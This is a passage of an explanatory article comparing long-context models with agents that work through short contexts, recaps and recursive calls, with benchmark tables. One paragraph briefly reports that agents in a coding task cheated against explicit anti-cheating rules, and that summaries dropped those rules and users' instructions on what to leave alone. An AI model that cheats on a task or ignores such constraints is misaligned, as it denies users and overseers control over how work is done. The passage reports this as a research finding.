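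4. A new conversation starts with only the original task and the recap.

Belcak and colleagues found that faithful summaries made poor recaps. The best recaps contained a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the current plan and only the facts needed for the remaining work.

In one recorded run, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a grammar book of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence and opened a 36-line passage around one of the matches. MiniMax's windowed hybrid did much worse than full attention on a similar task in which the book was in the prompt.

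The dependency remains when an agent reads this way. For the question about water losses and repair budgets, the agent might search for "leakage", note that the northern region lost the most, and then search for that region's repair budget. The second search still depends on the first, but a word in the notes now carries the information that attention would have carried, and an ordinary search program finds the distant passages.

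The table gives the scores, in percent, of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on all seven long-input benchmarks. The agent's context limit was 16,000 tokens, except on Needle in a Haystack, where it was 48,000.

| Benchmark | Opus, full input | Opus, agent | GPT, full input | GPT, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases and papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
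| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack (one planted fact) | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (artificial tasks) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (32 planted numbers) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all settings tested, the change ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT. The agent rarely needed its notes, with a median of zero or one recaps per question on every benchmark, and the total amount it read grew little as documents became longer. Most questions evidently needed only a small part of the text.

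### Did the full-input models get a fair chance?

The size of these gains depends on what the full-input models were allowed to do. The token counts that Belcak and colleagues list for each run suggest that none of the main comparisons was even.

On LOONG, the full-input version of Opus read about 170,000 tokens once per question and wrote about 200, while the agent wrote about 4,200. The full-input version of GPT wrote fewer than 100 tokens, and its agent wrote about 8,600. On AA-LCR, too, the full-input models read everything once and wrote little. They apparently answered in a single step, without tools and with almost no written reasoning, so the agents' lead may come from doing more work per question rather than from having a shorter context.

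Belcak and colleagues say the LongBench v2 baseline receives the entire input, but the 108 longest inputs alone total at least 18 million tokens, and GPT's baseline took in only 9.1 million new tokens across all 503 questions. The agent took in 9.6 million, and the two runs reread similar amounts. Unless the documents were already stored from an earlier run, the baseline probably read selectively too, but without the recaps. That would explain why the scores match to within the sampling error of about two points.

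The largest gains come from tests where the baseline probably didn't see the whole text. BABILong's 550 questions come in five input lengths, the longest a million tokens. If the questions are spread evenly, the longest inputs alone add up to 110 million tokens, but Opus's baseline read only 72 million across all lengths and GPT's 69 million. Opus accepts at most 200,000 tokens, so it also couldn't have read the full RULER inputs of 256,000 and 500,000. Cutting these inputs to fit would have removed evidence, and part of the agent's lead would then come from truncation.

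The results can't show that short contexts are better than long ones, or even as good, because no model was given the whole text along with the same search commands and the same room to reason. But the agent's scores do show that most AA-LCR questions don't require the whole text in view at once, whatever a fairer baseline would have scored. The agent never held more than 16,000 tokens, and it answered 83 to 84% of the questions correctly, although the inputs average 100,000 tokens and the questions require reasoning across documents.

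### Long series of actions

Belcak and colleagues also tested the agent on tasks where the context grows because the model takes many actions. This comparison is more even because the baseline has the same tools but keeps its whole history. The table gives the baseline score and the agent's range of scores over three or four context limits, from 48,000 tokens down to 8,000 on some benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Opus, full history | Opus, short contexts | GPT, full history | GPT, short contexts |
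| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 70.0 | 68.8–74.8 | 84.4 | 84.6–88.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3 | 64.3–68.0 | 79.3 | 77.7–80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 48.3–52.8 | 87.6 | 85.4–88.8 |
| FRAMES (questions across Wikipedia articles) | 81.0 | 77.3–79.7 | 90.2 | 86.9–88.7 |
| BFCLv3 (using tools over several turns) | 62.0 | 61.5–64.0 | 39.5 | 39.0–39.5 |
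| τ²-bench (customer service) | 79.3 | 78.2–79.3 | 73.9 | 73.9–77.2 |

The changes run from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. Each model's largest loss is on FRAMES, the benchmark that most directly tests combining scattered evidence, since each answer draws on 2 to 15 articles. Short contexts scored below the full history on FRAMES in all eight comparisons. The losses are small, but they are where one would expect them if recaps drop details that matter later.

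Most of these tasks never produced a long context. The median full-history run on SWE-bench Verified reached 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT. On FRAMES, the medians were 14,000 and 10,000. These contexts are short by the researchers' own definition. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, the median run on the first four benchmarks in the table contained no recap, so a tie on those benchmarks is weak evidence about long histories.

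The most extreme version is a better test because it forces a recap on every task. The model takes one action, updates a written description of the state of the work, and starts again with only the task and that description. The largest context in a typical task shrank to between 7,000 and 9,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT scored 82.4% and 84.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, but with only 89 tasks, either change could be noise. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work this way by default.

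Weaker models do less well with short contexts. A 16,000-token limit lowered the SWE-bench Verified scores of all five open-weight models that Belcak and colleagues tested. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from 72.6% to 67.8%, Step 3.7 Flash from 70.0% to 56.6%, and Qwen 3 Coder Next from 53.0% to 3.6%. Qwen's score fell mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between recaps. A long context partly makes up for a model's poor choices about what to keep.

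### What the notes leave out

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that once an agent's history is compacted into a summary, that summary is the only record of earlier steps available to the agent and for writing any later summary. An error or omission can therefore persist for the rest of the task. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatch in length settings. The agents continued with a fragment of their history, repeated finished work, and took 30 turns on average instead of 22.

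Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, argue that most tests hide such losses. A software task has a fixed goal, and the agent's progress stays in its files, so the agent can reread almost anything that a summary drops. They tested agents on three long tasks of this kind, including replicating machine-learning papers, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for the two models with windows of about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers at the 160,000-token threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 or more.

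Instructions are different because they often exist only in the conversation. In one task, the opening message included three rules against cheating, such as a ban on downloading the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started it. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requests for features, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

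Belcak and colleagues' agent avoids the first of these losses because every new conversation begins with the original task, but it can still lose details that emerge along the way, such as the results in their coin-toss example. Belcak and colleagues propose saving the whole history to a file. When Salle and colleagues tried this, it did not beat ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers even fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, though the drop may be chance, since they used only three papers with two runs each. The lack of any gain still suggests a limit to the remedy, which is that an agent will search the file only if something indicates that a detail is missing.

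Belcak and colleagues concede that some tasks may still need a long context. These are most likely tasks where the model can't tell, while reading a passage, that it will matter later, and where the question gives it no word to search for.

### When nearly every line matters

Searching saves work only if most of the text is irrelevant. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses tasks where much of the text is relevant. Its system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, outside the main model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and stores the answers in other variables. A short program can make thousands of these calls without their results entering the main model's context.

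The paper introduces OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version of Oolong in which each answer depends on nearly all pairs of items in a list. The table gives scores for GPT-5, but the calls on the separate pieces went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole input in context | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
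| Reading in order, with summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The evidence for each research question in BrowseComp-Plus is in a few of 1,000 documents, so summaries work fairly well. Salle and colleagues cite the agent's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs as evidence that summaries fail when every line counts. That is plausible, but this result hardly tests it because the list has 32,000 tokens and GPT-5 could hold 272,000, so the agent probably never had to summarise anything. It also cost about as much as reading the whole list directly.

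The last column does show that having the whole input in context isn't enough. GPT-5 had the full list, at a length that Belcak and colleagues would call short, and got almost nothing right. The recursive version succeeded by labelling small groups of items and leaving the pairing to code. A task can therefore depend on every pair of lines in a text and still be solved through a series of short readings. The test has only 20 questions, but that is enough to establish a gap as large as the one between 0.1 and 58.

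The method has drawbacks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, badly formatted output, long delays and sharply higher token use. The method also relies on each item making sense by itself. A worker can label a text message as spam without seeing the other messages, but it can't identify a masked character from a single scene, or tell whose costs are reimbursable from a legal provision that refers to another paragraph. In those cases, someone has to choose which distant text to include with each piece, which may require reading the rest.
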